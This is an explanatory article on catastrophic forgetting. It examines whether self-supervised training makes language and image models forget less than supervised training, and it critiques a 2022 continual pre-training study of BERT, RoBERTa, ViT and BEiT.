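# Does Self-Supervised Training Reduce Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models?

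## What is compared when self-supervised and supervised training are said to forget differently?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp decline in a neural network's earlier abilities or knowledge after it trains on new data. A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Nothing in this procedure protects what the network learned before, so a network that trains on one dataset and then on another, without access to the first, can end up good at the second and poor at the first. Researchers call this setup sequential learning or continual learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that "incremental learning" often means the same thing.

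Developers routinely train language models in such a sequence. They first train the model to predict the words in a huge body of ordinary text. This is self-supervised training, since nobody has to label anything. They then train the model further, either on more text or on inputs paired with desired outputs, which is supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning can weaken general capabilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages. In the experiments of *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it cut scores on such capabilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Some researchers have reported that models forget less when the later training is self-supervised. Judging that claim takes care, because the two kinds of training differ in more than one way and "forgetting" has more than one measure.

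### Early history

Researchers identified catastrophic forgetting at the end of the 1980s, while using small networks to model human memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the best-known demonstration, by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1 until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they fell to 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right. People who memorize one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget some of the first, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied items one after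 another.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that McCloskey and Cohen's network learned all the sums when they were mixed together throughout training. The forgetting therefore came from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity. One set of weights stores everything the network has learned, so a correction to 2+4 also shifts the answer to 1+4, which uses many of the same internal units. French pictures the weights as a point in a space. Training on the ones moves the network to a point that suits the ones, and training on the twos then moves it to another point, even if the old sums no longer come out right there.

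### Four losses

Modern language models read and write text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which are words or pieces of words. We write $p_\theta$ for the probability assigned by a model with weights $\theta$. Each of the four losses that matter here is a sum of terms $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct target. Each term is 0 when $p = 1$, about 0.69 when $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. Developers usually divide the sum by the number of targets, but the formulas below omit this division.

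The first loss is masked-word prediction, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used to train the model of that name:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $M$ is a random set containing 15% of the positions in the text, and $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted text. Devlin and colleagues replace the token with a mask symbol at 80% of the chosen positions and with a random token at 10%, and leave it unchanged at the remaining 10%. The model must predict $x_i$, the original token at each chosen position, from the words on both sides of it.

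Next-word prediction is the loss behind the GPT models and most of today's chatbots. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, used it in 2018 for the first GPT:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The symbol $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Each token in the text is a target once and then becomes context for the tokens that follow.

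To turn either kind of model into a classifier, say one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a developer adds a new output layer, or head:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log p_{\theta,W}(y \mid x), \qquad p_{\theta,W}(\cdot \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_\theta(x))$$

The vector $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's summary of the text $x$, and $y$ is the correct label, which somebody had to supply. The head $W$ is a table of numbers with one row for each possible label. Multiplying $W$ by the summary gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only $W$ is new, but Devlin and colleagues train all the weights $\theta$ along with it, so what the model learned earlier can be lost.

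The fourth loss is the one that turns a generative model into an assistant. Each training example is now a prompt followed by the desired answer, joined into one sequence of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open data, gives it in this form:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

The switch $m_j$ is 1 if token $t_j$ belongs to the answer and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. The model still receives the prompt as input, as part of $t_{<j}$, but is not trained to predict it.

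### One loss, several differences

When $m_j = 1$ for every $j$, the fourth loss is next-word prediction. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports using "the same autoregressive objective as for pretraining" for instruction tuning, but ignoring the loss on the prompt. The weights can also be fractional. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues gave prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and answer tokens a weight $\lambda_r$, both between 0 and 1. Ordinary instruction tuning is then $(\lambda_p, \lambda_r) = (0, 1)$, and the pre-training objective is $(1, 1)$. They trained 525 models to see which settings gave the best assistants. The best prompt weight was usually low to moderate, and the pre-training setting was best in only one of 15 pairings of model and dataset. They did not measure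 forgetting, but this continuous range of settings makes it hard to treat "supervised" and "self-supervised" as two separate kinds of training.

Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022) say in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* that the loss function determines whether learning is supervised. By that test, training a BERT classifier is supervised, but fine-tuning a chatbot hardly is, because its targets are tokens in a document that contains a question followed by an answer. People still call this fine-tuning supervised because a person or another model wrote the answer for the chatbot to imitate.

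A claim that models forget less under one kind of training than the other could refer to any of several differences, and the usual training set-ups combine these differences in different ways.

| Later training | Text | Tokens or labels that count | New head | Distance from the model's own writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word training on new documents | Ordinary documents | The chosen 15% | No | Depends on the documents |
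| Classification | Documents with labels | One label per document | Yes | Does not apply directly: the target is a label |
| Next-word training on new documents | Ordinary documents | All | No | Depends on the documents |
| Instruction tuning | Prompts and answers | Answers only | No | Depends on who wrote the answers |

Suppose a laboratory trains one copy of a model on medical textbooks and another on medical exam questions with answers, and the second copy forgets more. Both copies use the same loss formula, so the formula can't explain the difference by itself. The cause could be the question format, the smaller number of tokens counted in the loss, or a terse answer style that the model would never have produced unprompted. To isolate the effect of which tokens are counted, the laboratory would have to train a third copy on the exam questions and answers with every token counted. Comparing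 masked-word training with classification is harder because the new classification head starts from random values, so its early errors are large and cause large updates to the rest of the network.

The last column of the table needs its own measure. One option is to ask how improbable the original model finds the training text. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, compared reasoning examples that came from the model under training with examples that GPT-4o had written. The original model found its own examples much more probable, and training on them interfered less with what it already knew. Another option is to measure how far training has moved the model, using the KL divergence between its predictions before and after. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $v$,

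$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is 0 when the two agree and grows as they part. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), this divergence, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets, whichever training algorithm moved it. A later check in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) was less kind to the idea. On one dataset the correlation was moderate and in the expected direction; on another it was often reversed, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. Distance from the model's own writing is a serious candidate for part of what people attribute to labels. It is not yet a law.

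### Three claims that are easy to run together

Papers on this subject make at least three different claims, and evidence for one often turns up in support of another.

The *pre-training claim* is that a model first trained on broad, unlabeled data resists forgetting later, whatever form the later training takes. French's 1993 workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, describes an early precedent in which Hetherington first trained networks on a large set of items similar to those they would learn later. Interference then almost disappeared, because the new items' internal representations overlapped less. The benefit came from relevant earlier training, though, and the summary does not attribute it to the absence of labels.

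The *later-training claim* is that if two copies of an existing model are trained further in the second stage, one with labels and one without, the copy trained without labels forgets less. Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, conclude that self-supervised training retains earlier knowledge better than supervised training does. Bagus and colleagues thought the claim plausible, reasoning that a general learning criterion avoids over-specializing the network on one task, but they added that unsupervised continual learning faces the same challenges as supervised continual learning.

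The *added-loss claim* concerns a mixture: keep the labelled training, add a self-supervised term to the loss, and the term protects the model. In the first GPT paper Radford and colleagues already trained their classifiers on such a mixture,

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{next}},$$

with the weight $\lambda$ set to 0.5. They wanted better generalization and faster training, and did not present the extra term as a cure for forgetting. Later researchers have tried it as one, with mixed results. In one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), adding next-word prediction on substitute text made a fine-tuned model forget more than plain fine-tuning did.

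Each claim needs a different experiment. To test the pre-training claim, the experimenter varies how the model is first trained and keeps the later training fixed. To test the later-training claim, the experimenter keeps the first training fixed and varies the later training. To test the added-loss claim, the experimenter keeps the starting model and the labelled data fixed, and trains with and without the extra loss term. A finding that BERT forgets less than a network with random initial weights therefore supports the pre-training claim, but doesn't show how developers should update BERT. The later-training claim is the main question. It is the most disputed of the three for language models, and it bears directly on a choice developers face each time they want to add new knowledge to an existing model.

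### How to measure forgetting

The most direct measure is accuracy on an old task, with no retraining. Test the model on task $t$ right after it learns that task, test it again after the last task $T$, and average the drops. Wang and colleagues define forgetting this way. With accuracy as the score, and the sign chosen so that a positive number means a loss, the definition reads

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left( a_{t,t} - a_{T,t} \right),$$

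where $a_{s,t}$ is the accuracy on task $t$ after training on task $s$. Some papers report the same quantity with the opposite sign under the name backward transfer, so that negative backward transfer means forgetting. An average can hide a good deal of churn, and some researchers therefore count the individual answers that flip from right to wrong.

For the second measure, the experimenter retrains the model on the old task, often with a new head, and then tests it. For example, Cossu and colleagues retrain both the original and the updated model on a forgetting-control dataset, a task unlike the new data, and compare the two scores.

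A third measure, linear probing, falls between the other two. The experimenter freezes the model and trains only a linear classifier on its internal features. If the classifier does well, the features still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. In a made-up example, a model classifies film reviews with 92% accuracy. Its owner then trains all its weights on labelled legal documents, using a new head, and returns to the film reviews.

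| Test on film reviews | Before the legal training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old review head put back, no retraining | 92% | 54% |
| New linear classifier on frozen features | 90% | 82% |
| New head, all weights retrained for one pass | 92% | 91% |

On the first test, the model lost 38 points, which left it close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the last test, it lost only one point. Both results are correct. The legal training rearranged the model's internal features, so the old head, which was fitted to the earlier arrangement, no longer gives useful predictions. Most of the information about reviews survived, and brief retraining was enough to make it usable again.

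The forgiving test has its own weakness, because retraining also teaches. If a network with random weights reached 90% after the same single pass over the reviews, the 91% would reveal very little about memory. Hetherington and Seidenberg recognized this problem early. They repeated the addition experiment and got the same collapse, then retrained their network on the forgotten sums containing a one, mixed with sums containing a three that it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five. Over those five passes, the network did about as well on the unfamiliar threes, and the ones pulled ahead only over 25 passes. The network had therefore kept something, but less than the quick recovery suggests. French adds that later work found cases in which the loss was not so shallow or quickly reversible.

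Two further measures need no labels from the old task. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares a model's internal features before and after the later training. Run the same $n$ inputs through both versions, put the features into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row for each input, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version is then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

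where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the features have drifted. CKA ignores rotations. If the legal training had done nothing but rotate the feature space, CKA would stay at 1 while the old review head failed completely. The opposite can happen too, since features may drift in ways that no task the user cares about depends on. CKA is evidence about why a model forgets more than about how much.

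Perplexity on old text is the usual measure for generative models:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \right)$$

Perplexity is the next-word loss in more readable units. The first GPT had a perplexity of 18.4 on its book corpus, according to Radford and colleagues, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity on old text after new training is a sign of forgetting. But perplexity measures exactly what next-word training optimizes, so it may make training on raw text look better than it is. A model that has stopped following instructions can also still predict encyclopedia articles well.

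Which measure is right depends on how the model will be used. Users of a BERT-style model retrain it for every new task, so accuracy after retraining is close to what they will experience. A chatbot isn't retrained between questions, so the relevant measure is accuracy without retraining. Even if a short refresher would restore an ability, the person using the chatbot doesn't have access to it.

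## What did the 2022 study of continual pre-training test and find?

Cossu and colleagues measured forgetting by retraining the updated model on an old kind of task and then testing it, which is how a user of a BERT-style model would notice forgetting. They posted the study as a preprint in May 2022 and published a revised version in *Neural Networks* in 2024. Both versions cover language and image models and conclude that self-supervised continual pre-training is enough to mitigate forgetting, without any special technique for protecting old knowledge. Later papers repeat this conclusion in broad terms. For example, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) credits the study with finding that pre-training without labels does much to limit forgetting and that supervision makes performance worse. The finding about supervision rests on the image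 experiments, since continual pre-training in the language experiments never used labels.

### The procedure

Let $h_0$ be the original pre-trained model, and let the new data arrive in five batches. The experiment then runs as a loop.

1. Fine-tune a copy of $h_0$ on a forgetting-control dataset and record its accuracy, $A_0$.
2. Train the latest pre-trained model on batch $i$, with the same kind of objective as in its original pre-training. Call the result $h_i$.
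3. Fine-tune one copy of $h_i$ on a labelled task from the new domain, to check that the model learned something useful from the batch.
4. Fine-tune another copy of $h_i$ on the forgetting-control dataset and record its accuracy, $A_i$.
5. Return to step 2 with $h_i$ itself and the next batch.

Forgetting after batch $i$ is the difference $F_i = A_0 - A_i$. Pre-training never continues from the fine-tuned copies, so what they learn can't affect the next round. Each copy gets a new, randomly initialized head, while the pre-training head is kept from batch to batch, according to Cossu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Towards Real-World Data Streams for Deep Continual Learning*, which has a chapter on the same experiments.

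The forgetting-control dataset stands in for the original pre-training data, which the researchers assume is no longer available. It should therefore resemble the original data more than it resembles the new batches. Earlier studies had measured forgetting on tasks taken from the new data, and Cossu and colleagues objected that such results depend on the particular domains the model is learning. With their dataset, $F_i$ measures how much of its initial knowledge the model has lost, but not whether it retains what it learned from the first batch after training on the fifth.

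Step 3 was meant to show that the model had also improved on the new domain. A model that hardly changes will hardly forget, and Cossu and colleagues wanted to rule out this possibility, which they call "the uninteresting case". They ran this step for the language models but not for the image models.

### Physics abstracts

The language experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training recipe. Both models had 12 layers and were pre-trained on text that included Wikipedia. Each of the five batches contained 20,000 abstracts of scientific papers from two fields, and all ten fields were in physics and astronomy. Cossu and colleagues chose similar fields because a single technical term could otherwise reveal a paper's field. As a result, the text changes much more between Wikipedia and the first batch than between one batch and the next.

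The models trained on the abstracts by predicting masked words, with up to 30 passes per batch, and stopped early when they no longer improved. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was five times the rate used in fine-tuning, so the training had a fair chance of causing forgetting.

One forgetting-control task was to classify English tweets. The journal version calls this sentiment analysis, but each tweet is labeled with one of six emotions: anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise. One example on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, begins "im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself" and is labeled sadness. The other task was QNLI, in which the model predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

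| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, after five batches | BERT, original | BERT, after five batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in tweets | 93.40 | 92.90 | 93.05 | 92.45 |
| QNLI | 92.73 | 92.07 | 90.43 | 90.01 |
| Field of a physics abstract | 80.35 | 83.24 | 80.97 | 83.08 |

These losses are tiny. According to TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets, the tweet collection has 2,000 test messages, so RoBERTa's half-point drop amounts to ten more wrong answers. Chance variation in a test of that size is about as large. The tables give one number per condition and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell a drop this small from no drop. A variant of RoBERTa whose vocabulary grew by 149 technical words over the five batches ended at 94.10% on tweets, above the original.

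Shorter fine-tuning gave nearly the same results. With a single pass, RoBERTa's accuracy on tweets was 92.40% before pre-training on the abstracts and 92.20% after it. The largest drop across the two models and two tasks was BERT's on QNLI, from 90.43% to 89.29%.

The bottom row of the table shows whether the models learned anything from the new pre-training, since a model that learned nothing could also avoid forgetting. Both models did learn something, improving at classifying abstracts by 2.9 and 2.1 points. But the true gain may be smaller. An appendix to the journal version lists the original RoBERTa at 82.25%, not 80.35%, on what appears to be the same task, and at 82.26% after one round of pre-training on all the abstracts together. BERT rose from 82.57% to 83.49% in that comparison. The benefit was clearer with only one pass of fine-tuning, where RoBERTa rose from 79.27% to 81.01%.

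The same appendix reports that a RoBERTa with random initial weights and no pre-training reached 80.48% on the abstracts after ordinary fine-tuning. The labelled examples were therefore nearly sufficient for that task, and losing all of the original pre-training would have lowered accuracy by less than two points. Pre-training probably matters more for the tweet task, which has far fewer labelled training examples (16,000). But Cossu and colleagues do not report how a network with random weights does on tweets or QNLI, so we can't tell how far accuracy on those tasks could have fallen if the model had forgotten everything.

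Cossu and colleagues also propose a faster form of pre-training that uses only the examples whose loss is closest to the median. Using 10% of the abstracts cut training time about tenfold and lowered accuracy on the new domain by 7%. RoBERTa still scored 93% on tweets.

### Larger losses on SentEval

The third forgetting-control test was SentEval, a collection of 20 tasks that evaluate a model's numerical summaries of sentences. Ten are ordinary classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The other ten test whether the summaries contain linguistic information, such as the tense of the main verb. The classifiers that use these summaries are small, with logistic regression for the first group and one hidden layer of 50 units for the second. SentEval is probably a stricter test than the other two, because a small classifier can do less to repair damaged features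 than retraining the whole network can.

Pre-training on the abstracts did have an effect here. The table shows a selection of tasks, with fastText as a baseline. FastText is a much simpler method than BERT and gives each word the same vector in every context.

| SentEval task (accuracy, %) | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, after | BERT, original | BERT, after | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST2) | 89.46 | 85.67 | 84.51 | 80.62 | 82.30 |
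| Film reviews, five classes (SST5) | 51.27 | 46.88 | 45.48 | 43.21 | 45.10 |
| Film reviews, older collection (MR) | 84.35 | 80.95 | 80.46 | 76.37 | 78.20 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.20 | 90.20 | 92.80 | 88.40 | 83.40 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 90.84 | 85.89 | 88.96 | 85.96 | 49.67 |
| A word that does not belong | 68.65 | 62.45 | 65.86 | 60.99 | 49.96 |
| Sentence length | 87.03 | 87.33 | 86.11 | 87.58 | 64.20 |

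RoBERTa lost an average of 2.5 points across the ten classification tasks, and BERT lost 2.7. BERT's scores fell on all ten tasks and RoBERTa's on nine. Results on the linguistic probes were more mixed. Scores improved slightly on several probes, including those for sentence length and the depth of the grammatical tree, but both models became worse at detecting swapped words, words that do not belong and clauses in the wrong order. Those three tasks depend on knowledge of ordinary English, which training on physics abstracts would plausibly erode.

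In the preprint, Cossu and colleagues wrote that the models did not show "clear signs of forgetting" on SentEval, either against their original versions or against the simpler baselines. That was generous, since BERT scored higher than fastText on all three film-review tasks before the training and lower on all three after it. In the journal version, Cossu and colleagues interpreted the same numbers differently. They acknowledged a decrease in both models, "although not a catastrophic one", and suggested that the training had specialized the models' vocabulary to scientific abstracts.

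Linear probing gave losses of a similar size. RoBERTa's accuracy on tweets fell from 60.05% to 58.05%, with a low of 54.10% after the fourth batch. BERT's accuracy on QNLI fell from 77.87% to 73.44%. Cossu and colleagues describe the features as robust, and a drop of two to four points is not a collapse. But the claim of "almost zero forgetting" holds for the tests in which all the weights could readjust, and is weaker with less retraining. The sentiment results include both a half-point loss on tweets and a loss of nearly four points on film reviews.

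### Photographs

All the language models were trained to predict masked words, so those experiments could not show whether training with labels would have caused more forgetting. Cossu and colleagues made that comparison with images. The new data, again split into five batches, came from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. The forgetting-control dataset was CORe50, a set of images of everyday objects.

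The study tested three kinds of model, all originally pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection. ResNet is a convolutional network, an older design that scans an image with small filters. The Vision Transformer, or ViT, has the same general architecture as BERT but reads image patches instead of words. ResNet and ViT had both learned from ImageNet's labels and now learned from iNaturalist's. BEiT is also a transformer, but it trains by masked-image prediction. It receives an image with some patches hidden and predicts a code for each hidden patch. A separate, frozen network produces the codes from the original patches, so nobody has to label the images.

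| Accuracy on CORe50 before and after the five batches (%) | All weights retrained | One pass of retraining | Linear classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, labels | 94.72 → 74.35 | 94.28 → 57.60 | 82.50 → 22.01 |
| ViT, 12 layers, labels | 90.56 → 77.42 | 90.56 → 75.72 | 91.90 → 48.25 |
| BEiT, 12 layers, hidden patches | 90.15 → 86.46 | 82.51 → 77.06 | 52.75 → 52.51 |
| ViT, 24 layers, labels | 92.95 → 87.72 | 90.77 → 87.70 | 82.39 → 68.27 |
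| BEiT, 24 layers, hidden patches | 90.41 → 90.09 | 89.41 → 88.50 | 52.04 → 56.76 |

The study's main result is that, with 12 layers and full retraining, the supervised ViT lost 13.1 points of accuracy and the self-supervised BEiT lost 3.7. ResNet, also supervised, lost 20.4. The gap between ViT and BEiT is too large to dismiss as noise, and it was wider with a linear classifier, where ViT's accuracy fell by almost half and BEiT's hardly changed.

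The losses were uneven across batches. After the first batch, a fully retrained ViT was only 0.3 points below its starting score, while BEiT was 1.8 points below. ViT then dropped nine points during the second batch. Its linear probing score had already fallen from 91.90% to 79.38% after the first batch, so for that one batch, full retraining repaired most of the damage caused by training on labels.

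Cossu and colleagues used CKA to measure how much each layer had changed. The lower layers of every model stayed close to the original. The last layers of ViT and ResNet changed a lot, and those of BEiT much less. BERT and RoBERTa resembled BEiT, with high similarity in all layers. These results agree with the accuracy results, although high similarity could mean either that a model protected its old features while learning or that it learned little.

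### Is the objective the cause?

Cossu and colleagues describe their design as changing one factor at a time. ViT and BEiT share an architecture but train differently. BEiT and BERT share a kind of objective, but BEiT processes images and BERT processes words. However, ViT and BEiT trained differently at both stages. BEiT learned by predicting hidden patches, first on ImageNet and then on iNaturalist, while ViT learned from labels both times. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of pre-training from the effect of later training. BEiT might have kept more of what it had learned because its first training gave it more robust features, in which case labels in the second stage would have done it little harm. Testing this would require training copies of both models on iNaturalist, with and without labels.

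This design leaves out the situation developers of language models face: their model has already gone through self-supervised pre-training, and they want to know how training with labels will now affect it. None of the five image models in the table went from self-supervised training to training with labels. Cossu and colleagues write of an earlier image study that "it remains unclear whether self-supervision is the only factor" behind its result, and the same is true of their own result.

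A second gap is that Cossu and colleagues, to limit the number of experiments, did not test whether the image models had become better at recognizing plants and animals. They point instead to earlier studies and to the gains on physics abstracts, but BERT's gains on abstracts are not evidence of what BEiT learned from iNaturalist. If ViT learned to tell thousands of species apart while BEiT became only slightly better at filling in patches of leaves and feathers, BEiT would have changed less and forgotten less because it had learned less. The CKA results would look the same in that case. A fair comparison would measure how much each model forgot for a given gain on the new data.

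BEiT's linear-probing score also needs careful interpretation because it was low from the start. The original BEiT reached only 52.75% with a linear classifier, against 91.90% for the original ViT. BEiT's features held information about the objects that retraining could use but a linear classifier mostly could not. Its stable score of 52% shows that it lost little of the small amount of information a linear classifier could use. For anyone using frozen features, ViT was the better choice through the fourth batch, after which it still scored 60.49%. It fell below BEiT only after the fifth, by about four points.

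The larger models' results are the most awkward for the claim. After full retraining, a 24-layer ViT lost 5.2 points, compared with 13.1 for the 12-layer version. Making the model larger therefore reduced forgetting by about eight points, while replacing the 12-layer ViT with the 12-layer BEiT reduced it by about nine and a half. In the main text, Cossu and colleagues say that they saw no significant difference between the larger and smaller models, and they treat architecture as a negligible factor. In the appendix they make an exception for the large ViT, but they give a reason to distrust its result, because accuracy during its training usually peaked after one pass and then quickly got worse. They leave the effect of depth to future work. The large BEiT lost 0.3 points, so it still forgot less than the large ViT, but the size of the difference clearly depends on more than whether the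 training used labels.

The instability suggests a weakness in the test. Accuracy after retraining depends on how well the retraining went as well as on what the model retained. Even before any forgetting had occurred, the original 12-layer ViT scored 91.90% on CORe50 with a linear classifier but 90.56% with all its weights retrained, so retraining did not get the best accuracy from that model.

### The 19.95% figure

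In one experiment in the journal version, Cossu and colleagues did train a language model on labels in sequence. They taught RoBERTa to classify physics abstracts over five stages, with two new fields in each. After the last stage, it scored 19.95% on all ten fields without retraining. The score on tweets after self-supervised training was 92.90%, so the comparison seems to be strong evidence against training on labels.

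The two numbers are not comparable, because one is accuracy without retraining, the other is accuracy after it, and the tasks differ. RoBERTa assigned every abstract to one of the last two fields it had learned, as the caption to the results explains. With ten equally common fields, a model that does this scores 20% if it labels the abstracts from those two fields correctly. The 92.90% comes from a model that had just trained on thousands of labelled tweets with a new head.

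Two other results from the same experiment suggest that the classifier on top was much of the problem. Mixing 500 old abstracts into later training raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 52.94%. With DSLDA, which leaves the network's features fixed and updates only the classifier, accuracy reached 69.22%, not far from the 80% that Cossu and colleagues list for training on all the fields together. Self-supervised training beforehand did not help by itself. A RoBERTa model first trained on masked-word prediction with the first batch of abstracts scored 19.90% after the same sequence of labelled tasks.

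Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, show how much such a number can depend on the choice of test. They trained BERT on five labelled text-classification datasets in sequence: news topics, encyclopedia categories, two sets of product and business reviews, and questions from an online forum. Earlier work had found that BERT trained this way could end up with almost zero accuracy on the first task. After this training, Tao and colleagues froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier for each task. Average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order of the tasks, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all the tasks together.

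Supervised training in sequence therefore lowered BERT's score by two to four points under a test that retrained less of the model than Cossu's tests on tweets and QNLI did. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that features for different classes within a task stay in separate regions, but the regions for different tasks come to overlap, so a classifier shared by all the tasks confuses them. A new classifier for each task avoids the confusion. The collapse to 19.95% is therefore not evidence that labels destroy a language model's features. The result does not reverse Cossu's conclusion, however, because Tao and colleagues tested memory of the labelled tasks in the sequence, with large labelled datasets for the new classifiers, and did not test what BERT had kept from Wikipedia.

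Other researchers have studied how labelled training affects BERT's original knowledge. *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023) applies tests like those in SentEval to BERT after a sequence of labelled tasks. Most of the change was in layers 6 to 12, the upper half of the network, much as in Cossu's supervised image models. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) fine-tuned BERT to rank search results, answer questions and recognize names, then tested its knowledge of facts. All the fine-tuned models had forgotten some facts. The amount depended on the fine-tuning objective but not on the size of the dataset, and the ranking models forgot the least. This supports the general idea that the objective matters, but all the objectives compared were supervised, which suggests that "with labels" is too broad a category to predict how much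 a model will forget.

### The authors' replies and limits

Cossu and colleagues anticipate the objection that physics abstracts might simply be harmless data. They point to the 19.95% experiment, in which the same abstracts caused severe forgetting when RoBERTa learned to classify them in sequence, and argue that the data therefore cannot explain why forgetting was mild in the language results. This only partly answers the objection. The experiment shows that a model can forget how to classify one field of physics while learning others, but it doesn't show whether pre-training on physics abstracts would harm a model's ability to recognize emotions in tweets, which depends on the data. Cossu comes closer to this view in the thesis, which also covers two other kinds of data stream and concludes that forgetting "strongly depends on the properties of the data stream".

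Cossu and colleagues say their findings need further validation because they could study only a few datasets and configurations. Each run took between a few hours and about a day on one graphics processor, and they preferred to examine a small number of settings thoroughly. The whole stream of abstracts held 100,000 short texts, very little compared with the text already used to train BERT and RoBERTa. They saw no link between the length of the stream and the amount of forgetting, but five small batches from neighbouring fields are a weak test of that. They tested no models that generate text.

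The other limit they state is that continual pre-training does not suit cases in which one model must handle different tasks at once without further training, because it still requires a step of fine-tuning. They argue that this step takes little training, since one pass was usually enough to recover most of the original accuracy, and that quick relearning is itself one of the aims of continual learning. This is a good answer for someone who keeps a BERT-style model up to date and fine-tunes it for each new job, and the language results are reassuring for that use. The answer does not carry over to chatbots, which have to handle different tasks without being fine-tuned for each one.

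## In controlled image experiments, is it the missing labels that protect?

In the first image experiments, networks trained without labels usually forgot less than networks trained with them. Later work attributed much of that difference to a small extra network that self-supervised methods use during training. When researchers added this network to supervised models, those models outperformed the self-supervised ones in most tests.

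Image models allow a comparison that researchers rarely make for text. Every photograph in ImageNet has a class label, so an experimenter can train two identical networks on the same photographs, one with the labels and one without. Ordinary documents have no such labels, and rewriting them as questions and answers changes the text itself. Cossu and colleagues compared ViT and ResNet with BEiT, but they tested only one self-supervised method and did not check how much the image models had learned. Other groups compared several methods and also measured learning.

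### Learning from pictures without labels

Most of the other studies use a different kind of self-supervised objective from BEiT's. The program makes two distorted copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. A network could do this trivially by giving the same output for every picture, so each method needs a safeguard. SimCLR and MoCo push the outputs for different pictures apart, while SimSiam and BYOL process the two copies in slightly different ways. Barlow Twins minimizes

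$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of pictures, between output number $i$ for the first copy and output number $j$ for the second. The first sum is small when each output responds in the same way to both copies. The second is small when different outputs carry different information.

These methods produce features but no classifier, so researchers test the features with either linear probing or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the training pictures with the most similar features. Both tests need labels, even if the training did not use any.

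### The first comparisons

In *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Madaan, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained the same 18-layer ResNet on three collections of small images, each split into tasks. Each task contained two classes for CIFAR-10 and five for the other two. The table gives the average nearest-neighbour accuracy after the last task, followed by forgetting, which is the average drop from each task's best accuracy. None of these models had special protection against forgetting.

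| Final accuracy / forgetting | Labels | SimSiam | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 82.87 / 14.26 | 90.11 / 5.42 | 87.72 / 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 61.08 / 31.23 | 75.42 / 10.19 | 71.97 / 9.45 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 53.10 / 33.15 | 71.07 / 9.48 | 66.28 / 8.89 |

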